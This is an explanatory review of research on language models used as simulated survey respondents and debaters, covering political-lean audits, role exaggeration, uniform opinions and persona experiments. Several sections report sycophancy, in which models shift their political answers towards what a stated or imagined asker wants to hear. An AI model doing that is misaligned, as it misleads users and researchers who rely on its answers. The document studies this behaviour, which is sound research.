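# Biases of large language models as simulated social actors: political leaning, sycophancy to stated roles, and uniform opinions

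## What it means to use a language model as a simulated person

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. Since about 2022, social scientists, pollsters and technology companies have used them to stand in for people. They give the model a short description of someone, and the model answers survey questions, argues about politics or posts on an imitation social network as that person. Simulated people attract interest largely because they cost little and are available in any number. However, they differ systematically from the people they represent. Their opinions tend towards those the model would express without a role. They also exaggerate political roles or defer to whomever they are addressing, and they resemble one another too closely. Much of this comes from how developers make language models.

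### From predicting text to playing a part

At bottom the model is a conditional probability distribution,

p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

which gives every possible next token xₙ (a word or piece of a word) a probability that depends on the tokens before it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, illustrate this with the opening "Can you come", after which "home" is a likely continuation and "bananas" an unlikely one. Replace "come" with "eat" and the order reverses. To write a whole reply, the program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is partly random, the same opening can lead to different replies. A setting known as temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the program takes the likeliest token.

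The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers run the model over a huge body of books, articles, code and forum threads and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. The result is called a base model. Much of the text records people with opinions, so the model has to distinguish between those people to predict it well. For example, the likely next post in an argument about taxes depends on who is posting. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the base model to an author who must keep track of the beliefs and aims of many characters.

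A base model is awkward to use because it may continue a question with further questions, so developers train it again. In instruction tuning, they give it requests paired with good replies. In preference training, people or another model judge its replies, and reinforcement learning makes the preferred kind more probable. An "instruction-tuned model" here may have had both. Marks and colleagues favour the view that this later training selects and refines one character, a helpful Assistant, from the many available, though they are unsure how complete this account is. In this view, some character is always answering, and the later training largely determines which one. That would explain why a tuned model has a default stance, meaning the position it takes on a question when nobody has assigned it a role.

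A persona is text that describes the person a language model should simulate. Argyle and colleagues wrote their personas in the first person, with sentences such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican", and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, complete a sentence that also began in the first person. Later studies mostly address a tuned model as "you", so the persona is an instruction to the Assistant to play somebody else.

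*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as holding a distribution of characters that fit the text so far, rather than playing one character settled in advance. The distribution narrows as the text grows. The paper compares this to a game of twenty questions. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, and then regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot will sometimes name different objects, each consistent with its earlier answers, because it never chose one. Similarly, if a persona gives a man's party and age but not his views on carbon taxes, the model has no settled opinion for him and produces one from its training when asked.

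### One step of a simulation

An agent is one instance of a model with its own persona and memory, acting in a simulation. For example, the persona of an invented agent, Carl, might be a background story about a 58-year-old Republican with a hardware shop in Ohio. Carl could take part in a debate on climate policy run like those in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024). Between turns he exists only as text, so when his turn comes, the program assembles a prompt from his background story, the topic and everything the debaters have said so far. The model writes the next reply, the program adds it to the record, and the turn passes to another agent, which is usually the same model with a different background story.

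The experimenters measure Carl's opinion separately from what he says in the debate. Before the debate and after each round, they ask every agent to rate the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. They run the conversation at temperature 1 and this question at temperature 0, and they keep both question and answer out of the conversation record so that a rating cannot influence later replies or reach the other agents. A "change of opinion" in such a study is thus a difference between two ratings given outside the debate, and Carl's ratings could in principle be inconsistent with his speeches.

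Agents that run for days of simulated time pile up more history than a prompt can usefully hold. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, dealt with this in a small town of twenty-five agents that resembles the computer game The Sims. One of them, the pharmacist John Lin, began as a single paragraph about his job, family and neighbours, which the program split into phrases and stored as his first memories. Everything he later perceived went into the same store as plain sentences. Before he acts, the program scores each memory on three counts:

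- recency, which decays by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the memory was last used;
- importance, which the model itself rates from 1 to 10 (tidying a room got a 2, asking a crush on a date an 8);
- relevance, the closeness in meaning between the memory and the present situation.

The system rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, adds them with equal weight and puts the top memories into the prompt. Two or three times a day, the model also writes general conclusions from recent events. It draws up plans too, and the system stores both the conclusions and the plans as memories. A leaning in the model can therefore affect what it treats as important, what it concludes from that, and what it finally says.

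### What people use them for

*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) divides the field by whether the simulated people meet. Where they do not, the main product is the synthetic survey sample. Argyle and colleagues, who call theirs a silicon sample, started from an obvious difficulty: the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters. Let B stand for a backstory and V for a vote. Left to itself, the model implies a vote share of

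P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B),

summed over all backstories, with P(B) skewed towards whoever wrote the training text. Their remedy is to take the backstories from a representative survey, the American National Election Studies (ANES), and ask the model only for P(V | B), the vote given the backstory. This works if the model gets that conditional part right. They name the requirement algorithmic fidelity: the patterns linking ideas, attitudes and social background in the model must mirror those within real groups. Choosing better backstories cannot mend a wrong P(V | B), which is where the biases defined below do their damage.

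Companies have taken up the idea quickly. The start-up Simile raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion to build AI "twins" that firms survey in place of customers (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*). Aaru (see Roytburg, 2026, *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients*) sells predictions from simulated populations as a rival to survey data. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses focus groups of synthetic voters for political campaigns. Pollsters are more cautious. A Pew Research Center report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), found that synthetic samples exaggerate differences between subgroups and make some answers look nearly universal.

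When the simulated people interact with each other, the method is usually called generative social simulation. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) discusses only cases in which individual human-like agents interact in a shared environment and produce a collective outcome, which excludes teams of agents that write software together. The town in *Generative Agents* and simulated social networks are both examples. In the simulation used in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026), an agent gets a feed of ten posts and may repost one, share a news headline with a comment, or do nothing. If it reposts, the program shows it the post author's short biography and follower count and asks whether to follow that author. Repeated thousands of times, these decisions build a network,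 and researchers can then measure how far Democrats and Republicans have separated.

### Written rules and inferred ones

Simulating a society from the bottom up is much older than language models. Agent-based models go back to Thomas Schelling's work on segregation in the early 1970s, in which simulated households move house according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Models of opinion in this tradition typically give each agent a number x, say from −1 to 1, and an equation for changing it when agent i meets agent j:

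xᵢ ← xᵢ + μ(xⱼ − xᵢ).

Here μ, between 0 and ½, sets how far i moves towards j. If j follows the same rule at the same time, the two move closer together and their average does not change. The rule favours neither side, as anyone can confirm by reading it.

Critics have questioned whether people behave like the agents in agent-based models. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) recount the long-standing complaints that the agents crudely followed if-then rules, that modellers often chose those rules because they seemed sensible, and that a model with enough adjustable parameters can match nearly any data. Agents that converse and remember partly address the first complaint. The other two remain, and Larooij and Törnberg think language models may make them worse, because it is nearly impossible to establish why a particular model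 gives a particular output.

An older model might have a parameter for homophily, the preference for similar contacts. Michailidis and colleagues give as its modern counterpart the instruction "You strongly prefer to connect with like-minded others." Nobody has specified how much "strongly" weighs against the other sentences in the prompt, so the language model has to infer it. If two agents both move left during a debate, there is no μ to inspect. They may have moved because of the arguments, the wording of the personas, or an inclination in the language model that nobody specified.

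### One simulated Republican and three biases

Bias here means a difference between the agents and the people they represent, not an opinion that is false or unpleasant. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) state in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that a simulation which reproduces a prejudice its subjects really hold is accurate in that respect. Training a model to be inoffensive can therefore make it a worse simulator.

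As an invented example, suppose real Republicans who match Carl's description rate the seriousness of climate change at 4 out of 10 on average, with many at 0 or 1 and a fair number at 7 or 8. Suppose the model answers 8 when given no role.

Carl may drift towards the default stance. He might open at 4, concede a point about flooding, and rate the problem at 7 by the end. Taubenfeld and colleagues observed this kind of drift in partisan agents during their debates. An opinion that agents drift towards, wherever they start, is called an attractor, and here it is near 8.

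Carl may instead become a caricature who rates the problem at 0, calls it a hoax and brings every question round to gun rights. This is role exaggeration, in which an agent expresses its role more strongly or more uniformly than the people who hold it. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, call a simulation a caricature only if its output is distinguishable from what the model writes for an unmarked "person" on the same topic and also exaggerates the traits typical of the persona at the expense of the topic. Both conditions are needed because Republicans do differ from other people on climate policy, so a useful simulation of Carl should differ too.

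Sycophancy can produce answers that look much the same. It is a shift towards the known or inferred views of whoever the model is addressing, so a sycophantic Carl would rate the problem at 7 when talking to a climate campaigner and at 1 when talking to an oil worker. Anthis and colleagues regard it as a direct consequence of instruction tuning. They also suggest that a demographic label in the prompt may lead the model to infer which answers a user of that description would like. Given "I am a Republican", the model would then tailor its answers to please a Republican user instead of simulating a Republican, and the answers may be just as exaggerated.

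The remaining possibility is that Carl answers 4, which is right on average, but five hundred other simulated Republicans also answer 4, so the deniers and the worried are missing. This loss of variety in opinions is called homogenisation, and it can arise whether or not the simulated people talk to one another. Anthis and colleagues trace it to both stages of training, in which the model learns first to predict the next token and then to give replies that users prefer. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, add that when agents vary too little, simulations may neglect marginal groups altogether.

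These faults overlap, since a caricature that every agent shares also reduces variety. They can also hide one another. The default stance pulls Carl's answer up from 4 towards 8, while exaggeration pushes it down towards 0. If the two balance, he answers 4, the correct value, even though both faults are present. A researcher who words the persona more forcefully to stop the drift towards the default may let exaggeration dominate instead. But for a simulated Democrat whose real counterparts average 7, both faults push the answer up.

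### A fault in the model or in the persona

When Carl does come out as a zealot, the wording of his persona may be a cause as well as the model. Cheng and colleagues describe any simulation by its context, model, persona and topic, and researchers word the persona themselves. Michailidis and colleagues build personas from ANES data, in which respondents rate parties, politicians and groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Following earlier practice, they turn any rating of 10 or less into a statement that the agent hates the party, politician or group, and any rating of 90 or more into a statement that the agent loves it. A respondent who rated the Democrats 10 is therefore described as hating them, while a rating of 11 produces no such statement.

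Respondents are also asked for a position on every survey item, but the survey does not record how much they care about each one. Someone who dislikes the other party but rarely thinks about it becomes an agent whose instructions include that dislike at every step, alongside details such as a taste for podcasts. Michailidis and colleagues call this a problem of salience. If such an agent behaves like a fanatic, it is more or less following its instructions.

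The same distinction helps in reading the debates of Taubenfeld and colleagues. Their prompt for generating background stories specified opposed positions on the debate topics, so the experimenters created the initial gap between the parties, but no persona included an instruction for a Republican agent to give ground afterwards. To measure the model's default position, they added an agent whose only instruction was "You are an American". The effects of the persona and the model still can't be fully separated, because the model wrote the background stories, as it does in many studies, and its leanings may already be in them. The model also determines how much weight each sentence of the persona carries. A practical test is to change one thing at a time, either by deleting a sentence from the persona and keeping the same model, or by changing the model and keeping the persona word for word.

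## Political questionnaires given to models with no assigned role

To tell whether Carl has drifted towards the default stance, we need to know that stance. Researchers usually measure it with an audit, in which they put a fixed set of political questions to a model that has no persona, score its answers and place the result on a scale from left to right. They borrowed the questions and scoring from research on people, where an ideology score counts as a fairly stable fact about the respondent, but it is much less clear that a model's score is stable.

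### Scoring a model's politics

The best-known instrument is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz in which respondents agree or disagree, strongly or mildly, with 62 statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave this quiz and two other instruments to six models. They scored strong agreement as +2, agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and strong disagreement as −2, and reversed the sign when agreement was the left-wing answer, so the average runs from −2 (left) to +2 (right).

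By one count, agreement is the right-wing answer to 36 of the quiz's 62 statements and the left-wing answer to 20, while the other six have no clear direction. Someone with no political views who mildly agreed with everything would get a right-leaning score of (36 − 20)/62, or about +0.26. If models tend to agree with whatever they read, as people often do in surveys, they will look more right-wing on the quiz than they are.

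The Pew Research Center uses another quiz, the Pew Political Typology, to sort Americans into political groups. Törnberg and Schimmel score 25 of its multiple-choice items from −1 to +1, again with the left as negative. On both quizzes the zero point depends on which statements the quiz-makers chose, so we cannot tell from a score of −1 which real people the model resembles.

Comparison with survey data avoids this. Pew's American Trends Panel (ATP) records how thousands of Americans answered each question, and researchers can split them by party. They then measure how far the model's answers are from each party's with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement that would turn one set of answers into the other. For an item with K ordered options,

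W = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ |F(k) − G(k)|,

where F(k) and G(k) are the shares of the two groups that chose option k or a lower one, and k runs from 1 to K − 1. Dividing by K − 1, the largest movement possible, keeps the result between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, an item has four options, from "a very serious problem" to "not a problem". Democrats divide 50/30/10/10% across the options, Republicans divide 10/10/30/50%, and the model always chooses option 1. For the Democrats' answers to match the model's, 30% of them must move one step, 10% two steps and 10% three steps. That makes 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.8 steps per person, and dividing by 3 gives 0.27. The Republicans need 0.1 + 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.2 steps, which gives 0.73, so the model counts as closer to Democrats on this item. The results for the other options follow.

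| The model always chooses | Distance to Democrats | Distance to Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Option 2 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Option 3 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Option 4 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Because each party's answers are spread over all four options, a model that always picks the same option is at least 0.27 away from either party. Options 1 and 2 are also equally close to the Democrats, so counting the items on which a model is "closer to Democrats" cannot distinguish moderate answers from extreme ones.

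### The left lean and the forced choice

The early studies all found that models leaned left or liberal. In *The Political Ideology of Conversational AI*, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) gave ChatGPT the Political Compass Test, which has an economic and a social axis, and its answers placed it in the left-libertarian quadrant. In the same year, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced the comparison with Pew's survey data in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* and found that leading models resembled educated, liberal respondents more than the general public. In Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, Santurkar also complained that some models "often simply express the dominant viewpoint of certain groups", a criticism of their lack of variety as much as their political direction.

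Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, objected that forced choices and wording drive such results. In ordinary use, a chatbot can answer a question about the death penalty by setting out the arguments. In an audit, it has to pick a lettered answer, and its choice may change with the wording of the statement or of the instruction to choose.

An October 2026 test shows how much a model's answer can depend on whether the prompt demands a choice. Convovo, a design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. Local opinion made only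 a modest difference, since GPT still chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. OpenAI replied that Convovo had used the developer interface and that this does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the consumer apps did decline the question, but Parikh later got recommendations from them with simple prompts, and these largely matched the earlier ones.

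OpenAI's argument is reasonable for chatbots. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests for voting advice make up about 0.01% of US conversations with the company's model Claude. A simulation, however, consists largely of forced choices. Carl has to give a rating, cast a vote or pick one of ten posts to share, and he cannot reply instead that both sides have good arguments. Forced answers are therefore the relevant ones for a simulation, as long as the audit's questions are worded in the same way as the simulation's.

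Newer audits mostly find the same lean, with exceptions. *Beyond partisan leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put ANES and Pew questions to 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East, without personas. Most leaned centre-left or left. Neither a model's size nor whether it was openly released predicted much, and Peng and colleagues infer that the developer's later training and institutional setting matter more. That would fit the contrast between GPT and Grok. Stanford GSB describes work by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which people overwhelmingly perceived a left slant in some of the most popular models, and a small change to the prompt made many of them more neutral.

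### Sweden and Japan

Results are less uniform outside the United States. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden had six models write just over 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. They classified each text as for, against or neutral and compared the results with the positions of the parliamentary parties. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports no clear preference for any party, although Grok deviated strongly on migration, crime and gender. GPT landed in the middle mostly by writing balanced texts. Such texts avoid taking a position, so they don't necessarily indicate a centrist one, and a forced choice might still have produced a lean.

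Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked five models with web search whom 36,300 invented voters should vote for in Japan's 2026 general election. For profiles that gave only details such as sex and region, the models showed no uniform left lean, and three of them recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party in 41 to 50% of cases, more than any other party. The other two refused to answer more than half the time.

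When the voter opposed amending the constitution, the probability of a recommendation for the Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, even though two smaller left-wing parties held the same position. Demographic details moved recommendations by 7 points at most. Miyazaki and Hall attribute the preference for the Communists to what the models can read online, since the party keeps its site and newspaper open to AI systems while major Japanese news outlets block them. Their evidence is mainly a count of citations, and it only partly fits this explanation. GPT-5 Mini relied most on party websites, but the largest effects came from two versions of Grok, which cited national newspapers more. Still, an audit of a model with web search partly measures the web pages the model finds.

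### The developers' own tests

AI companies have an obvious interest in the question, and two of them have published tests that avoid multiple choice. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic phrased in five ways from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another model grades the replies on five faults:

- dismissing the user's view;
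- amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully;
- refusing to engage without good reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Among OpenAI's older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models stayed close to objective on neutrally worded prompts and did worse on emotionally charged ones. A year later, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) still referred to this evaluation and gave no newer scores.

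Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests instead. A model might have to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and then, separately, for the Republicans'. A Claude model checks whether the two replies are equally thorough and helpful. Over 1,350 pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. As a grader, GPT-5 agreed with the Claude grader on 92% of pairs, but Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that the two differed widely on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed replies that sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

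Later Claude models score close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3% for that model and 94.9% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a further slight improvement over Opus 5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic now gives three of its models 99%.

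These are measures of equal treatment, and a model can treat both sides equally while having a marked default stance. It could write excellent essays for both sides of the healthcare debate and still pick the Democratic option whenever it had to choose. Törnberg and Schimmel's audit, which includes several of the same models, supports this. On the Political Compass Test, Llama 4 had the most central score, at −0.42, despite having by far the worst score for even-handedness. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 94% on even-handedness, was among the models between −1.10 and −1.18. The comparison is rough because the two tests set the models up differently, but a score of 99% on Anthropic's test is not evidence that agents playing Republicans will stay Republican.

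### When the asker names a party

All the questionnaire audits assume that it does not matter who is asking, but nobody had tested this properly. Törnberg and Schimmel did so in April 2026 with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They first asked every question without any introduction, which gave 9,858 responses. They then took the 500 ATP items on which the parties differed most, together with both quizzes, and asked each question under six conditions that differed only in how the asker was described. This gave another 21,132 responses, for a total of 30,990.

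When prompts included no introduction, every model leaned left on all three questionnaires. Scores ranged from −1.23 to −0.42 on the Political Compass Test and from −0.70 to −0.18 on the Pew Typology. The models were closer to Democrats on 57 to 63% of all 1,540 ATP items, a fairly mild lean, and on 70 to 77% of the 500 most partisan items.

When the asker wrote, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," the share of the 500 items on which the models were closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, to between 14 and 43%. On the Political Compass Test, GPT-5 went from −1.07 to +0.47 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.26 to +0.73. Only GPT-4o remained left of centre, at −0.50. When the asker was "a progressive Democrat", the share closer to Democrats rose by just 10 to 17 points. The average shift in Wasserstein distance was 0.081 towards the Republican and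 0.010 towards the Democrat, so the models moved about eight times as far to the right as to the left.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the asymmetry arises because the models were already adapting to an assumed asker when none was introduced. In a follow-up on the 30 most partisan items, they had each model name the answer that the asker would want to hear before giving its own. The models named the Democrat-coded option in 75% of cases with no introduction, 87% with the progressive asker and 19% with the conservative one. When asked to describe the unnamed asker, the models mentioned a researcher, a pollster or someone similar in 94% of the descriptions. If so, the left lean in audits is partly sycophancy towards an imagined academic.

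### Testing that explanation

At least part of this apparent sycophancy is adaptation to the asker rather than role-play. A model could easily read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like one, and Törnberg and Schimmel concede that some of this probably happens. The best evidence that role-play isn't the whole explanation comes from two milder introductions in their experiment, in which the asker is a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or at the Center for American Progress, a progressive one. Neither introduction can be read as assigning the model a role, yet the same asymmetric pattern appeared, at a smaller size.

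A ceiling effect, however, could produce the asymmetry. A model that starts near the left end of the scale has little room to move further left. Suppose that on the invented item above, the model chooses option 2 by default and switches to option 1 for a progressive asker. Its answer has become more extreme, but its distance to the Democrats is 0.27 both times, so this measure records no movement. If it switches to option 3 for a conservative asker, its distance to the Republicans falls from 0.47 to 0.27.

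The shares of items show a similar pattern. At the midpoints of the ranges that Törnberg and Schimmel report, the models start closer to Democrats on about 73.5% of the 500 items. With a progressive asker, that share can rise by at most 26.5 points, and it rises by about 13.5, or half. With a conservative asker, it can fall by up to 73.5 points, and it falls by about 45, or three fifths. Relative to the available room, the two effects are nearly equal. The ratio of eight is also rather fragile because its denominator, the leftward shift, is so small. Another of their analyses gives a ratio of 13, and when they averaged four runs, the leftward shift in distance to the Democrats disappeared, so no ratio can be calculated.

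Törnberg and Schimmel accept that their data fit a ceiling effect, but they want to rule out the idea that training has made models resist conservative cues. They report that the further left a model's default answers were, the further right it moved for the conservative asker (r = +0.80). They call this the signature of accommodation, arguing that a model with firm left-wing commitments should move less.

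The correlation of 0.80 is weak evidence because it comes from only six models, two of them from the same company. The usual 95% interval runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.98. The shift is also the difference between the default answer and the later one, so the default answer enters both sides of the correlation. For example, if one model starts closer to Democrats on 80% of items and another on 60%, and a conservative asker brings both down to 20%, they shift by 60 and 40 points. Any group of models that started at different levels and all ended up at 20% would give a correlation of exactly 1, whether their defaults came from real commitments or from guesses about the asker. Six models can support the simpler claim that the direction is consistent. All six moved further right than left, and if the two directions were equally likely for each model, a result this one-sided would occur by chance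 in 2 of 64 cases.

The asymmetry therefore follows from the left-wing starting point, whatever caused it, and is not evidence that the models imagine an academic asking the questions. The follow-up questions are more direct evidence, but they can also be interpreted another way. On a scale of political views from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models' descriptions of the unnamed asker averaged 3.9, almost exactly neutral. Yet the models said this asker wanted the Democrat-coded answer three times out of four. They may be treating that answer as the sensible one and attributing it to the asker, as people also do.

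If the left lean were mainly sycophancy toward academics, it should shrink when the asker is clearly someone else. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this in a small additional experiment, with the asker presented as "an ordinary American answering a survey", a retiree with a postal survey or a student with civics homework. On the 30 most partisan items, the ordinary American moved the average distance to the Democrats by 0.035 and the retiree by 0.032, compared with 0.469 for the conservative Republican. The student made practically no difference. About two thirds of the ordinary American's small effect came from GPT-5 alone. Most of the left lean in these six models is therefore probably a default that holds for a wide range of non-partisan askers but weakens easily when the asker identifies as a conservative Republican.

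In OpenAI's evaluation, charged liberal questions reduced the objectivity of replies more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI graded open-ended text for any loss of balance, so this does not contradict the questionnaire result, but it is evidence against a general rule that models yield more to conservatives.

Models also accommodate real users much less than the results with party labels would suggest. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) had 160 Americans ask election questions from their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. In the preliminary analysis, with memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, and only 2 of 576 answers about voting contained an outright recommendation. The larger effect that Törnberg and Schimmel found is probably the better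 guide for simulations, because simulated agents often state their party in the first sentence, whereas a real user's politics usually have to be inferred from scattered remarks.

### From the default stance to a role

A default stance is evidence of how a particular model answers particular questions under stated conditions, including the answer format, who is asking and any web access. Under those conditions, the stance can be quite reliable. When Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the main part of their experiment, the models usually chose the same answer letter again. But an audit cannot identify a single position that the model will take in every conversation, and a score for GPT-5 need not hold for GPT-6.1.

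The model's default leaning still matters for Carl, because the model has to fill in whatever his persona leaves out, such as his views on nuclear power, and the audits indicate which way it is likely to err. On the issues that divide the parties most sharply, the model should be able to play him better than the audits alone would suggest. If a few words about a conservative asker can move most models past the midpoint, a conservative role should be able to do so as well. The role may lose its effect in a long conversation, once its description is far back in the text, as in the debates where partisan agents drifted back towards the model's own view.

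Sycophancy can also affect Carl's answers through the people who address him. Each debate opponent has a visible party, and the experimenter also addresses him when asking for his rating between rounds, even if the question names no asker. Törnberg and Schimmel tested models without personas, so their figures do not show how much a model already playing Carl would adjust its answers to suit the asker. But an experimenter can easily adapt their design by asking Carl for his rating three times from the same point in the debate, once with no asker named, once as a Democrat and once as a Republican. If the three ratings differ, part of what looks like Carl's opinion is a response to the person asking.

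## Experiments that assign the model a political role

If a model's answers move to the right when a researcher writes "You are a conservative", the model has followed its instructions. The same shift is sycophantic when a user writes "I am a conservative", because nobody asked the model to change its view. The answers may be identical in both cases, so we can call a shift a bias only if we know what the prompt asked for and what a good answer would have been.

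*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) defines perspective sycophancy as behaviour that "excessively mirrors" a user's viewpoint. Judging what is excessive requires a standard, which real users supplied in that study by rating how closely a model's explanations of policy matched their own politics, both with and without their past conversations in the prompt. A simulated Republican does not correspond to a particular user who could give such ratings, so the standard has to come from real Republicans, and the simulation can fall short of it in several ways.

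A persona such as Carl may exaggerate the role. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), the answers of agents with demographic personas correlated across issues about 1.5 to 2.4 times as strongly as those of real respondents. A persona may also lean the right way but express the wrong opinions. *Political Bias in LLMs* (Münker, 2025) gave open models political personas and a questionnaire on moral values, and found that the conservative personas matched real conservatives particularly badly. Or a persona may start out convincingly and fail to hold the role, as Carl does if he starts at 4 on climate change and ends at 7.

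### Members of parliament in the first and second person

*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, compared the two pronouns directly. It used the Wahl-O-Mat, an online guide that Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes before elections. Each edition has 38 statements, which the parties themselves answer with "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". The experiment took 418 statements from eleven elections between 2021 and 2023. Six commercial models from 2023 and 2024, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, answered each statement ten times.

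A model's alignment with a party is its average score over the statements. The model scores 1 when it gives the party's answer, 0 when it gives the opposite answer, and ½ when only one of the two is neutral. A perfect imitation would score 100%, and a model that always answered "neutral" would score at least 50% with every party.

The personas were the leaders of the parliamentary groups, each described by name, party, gender, year of birth and education. One prompt introduced the leader as the user ("I am"), and the other assigned the leader's role to the model ("You are"). The table shows GPT-3.5's resulting agreement with the leader's own party, in per cent.

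| Leader's party | No persona | "I am" | "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 58.8 | 69.2 | 65.4 |
| Greens | 63.5 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| SPD (social democrats) | 61.6 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| FDP (economic liberals) | 53.3 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| CDU-CSU (conservatives) | 54.7 | 63.4 | 67.8 |
| AfD (right-wing) | 43.3 | 54.6 | 55.9 |

When the prompt said "I am Friedrich Merz", who then led the conservatives in parliament, alignment with the CDU-CSU rose by 8.7 points. Batzner and colleagues had expected "You are" to have a much stronger effect than "I am", but they report no notable difference. This holds on average, since the six leaders gained 8.9 points under "I am" and 8.6 under "You are". Individual leaders differed more, in opposite directions that largely cancelled out. "You are" moved the Merz persona 4.4 points further than "I am" did, whereas "I am" moved the Left's leader 3.8 points further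 and the Greens' leader 3.0. The standard deviation between repeated runs was only 0.5 to 1.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger gaps. The wording may explain them, because only the "You are" prompt mentioned that the person sits in the German parliament.

GPT-3.5 also imitated politicians poorly under either prompt. Even when told to be Merz, its agreement with his party rose by only 13 percentage points from its own answers, when full agreement would have required a rise of 45. Told to be Alice Weidel of the AfD, it agreed with the CDU-CSU (63.8%) and the FDP (63.7%) more than with the AfD (55.9%). This is the opposite of caricature, at least in terms of party positions. The model may have lacked the information about party positions needed to imitate these politicians. In the conference version of the paper, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) asked the models how each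 party had answered, and accuracy was low, especially for the SPD and the CDU-CSU.

The later version also found large differences between models. With a CDU-CSU persona, alignment with that party rose by over 24% for GPT-4o, over 12% for Cohere's Command R+ and just over 2% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude's small change is hard to interpret, because a model that generally avoids taking positions will look as if it resists personas. Without a persona, Claude chose "neutral" so often that only 14.8% of its answers exactly matched the CDU-CSU's.

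### Personalisation or sycophancy

Batzner and colleagues preferred to call the shift "personalization" because the two pronouns had such similar effects. By 2025 they called it persona-based steerability and warned against using the word sycophancy at all. They argued partly that the word suggests flattery, and a questionnaire cannot show that a model intends to flatter anyone. That is true, but sycophancy as defined earlier is a pattern in the answers and does not require intention.

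The similarity of the two results does not support their conclusion either. Of the two prompts, only "You are Friedrich Merz" permits the model to answer as Merz. If "I am Friedrich Merz" produces the same shift, the model is adapting to a user's stated identity as much as to an assigned role, which looks more like strong sycophancy than like its absence.

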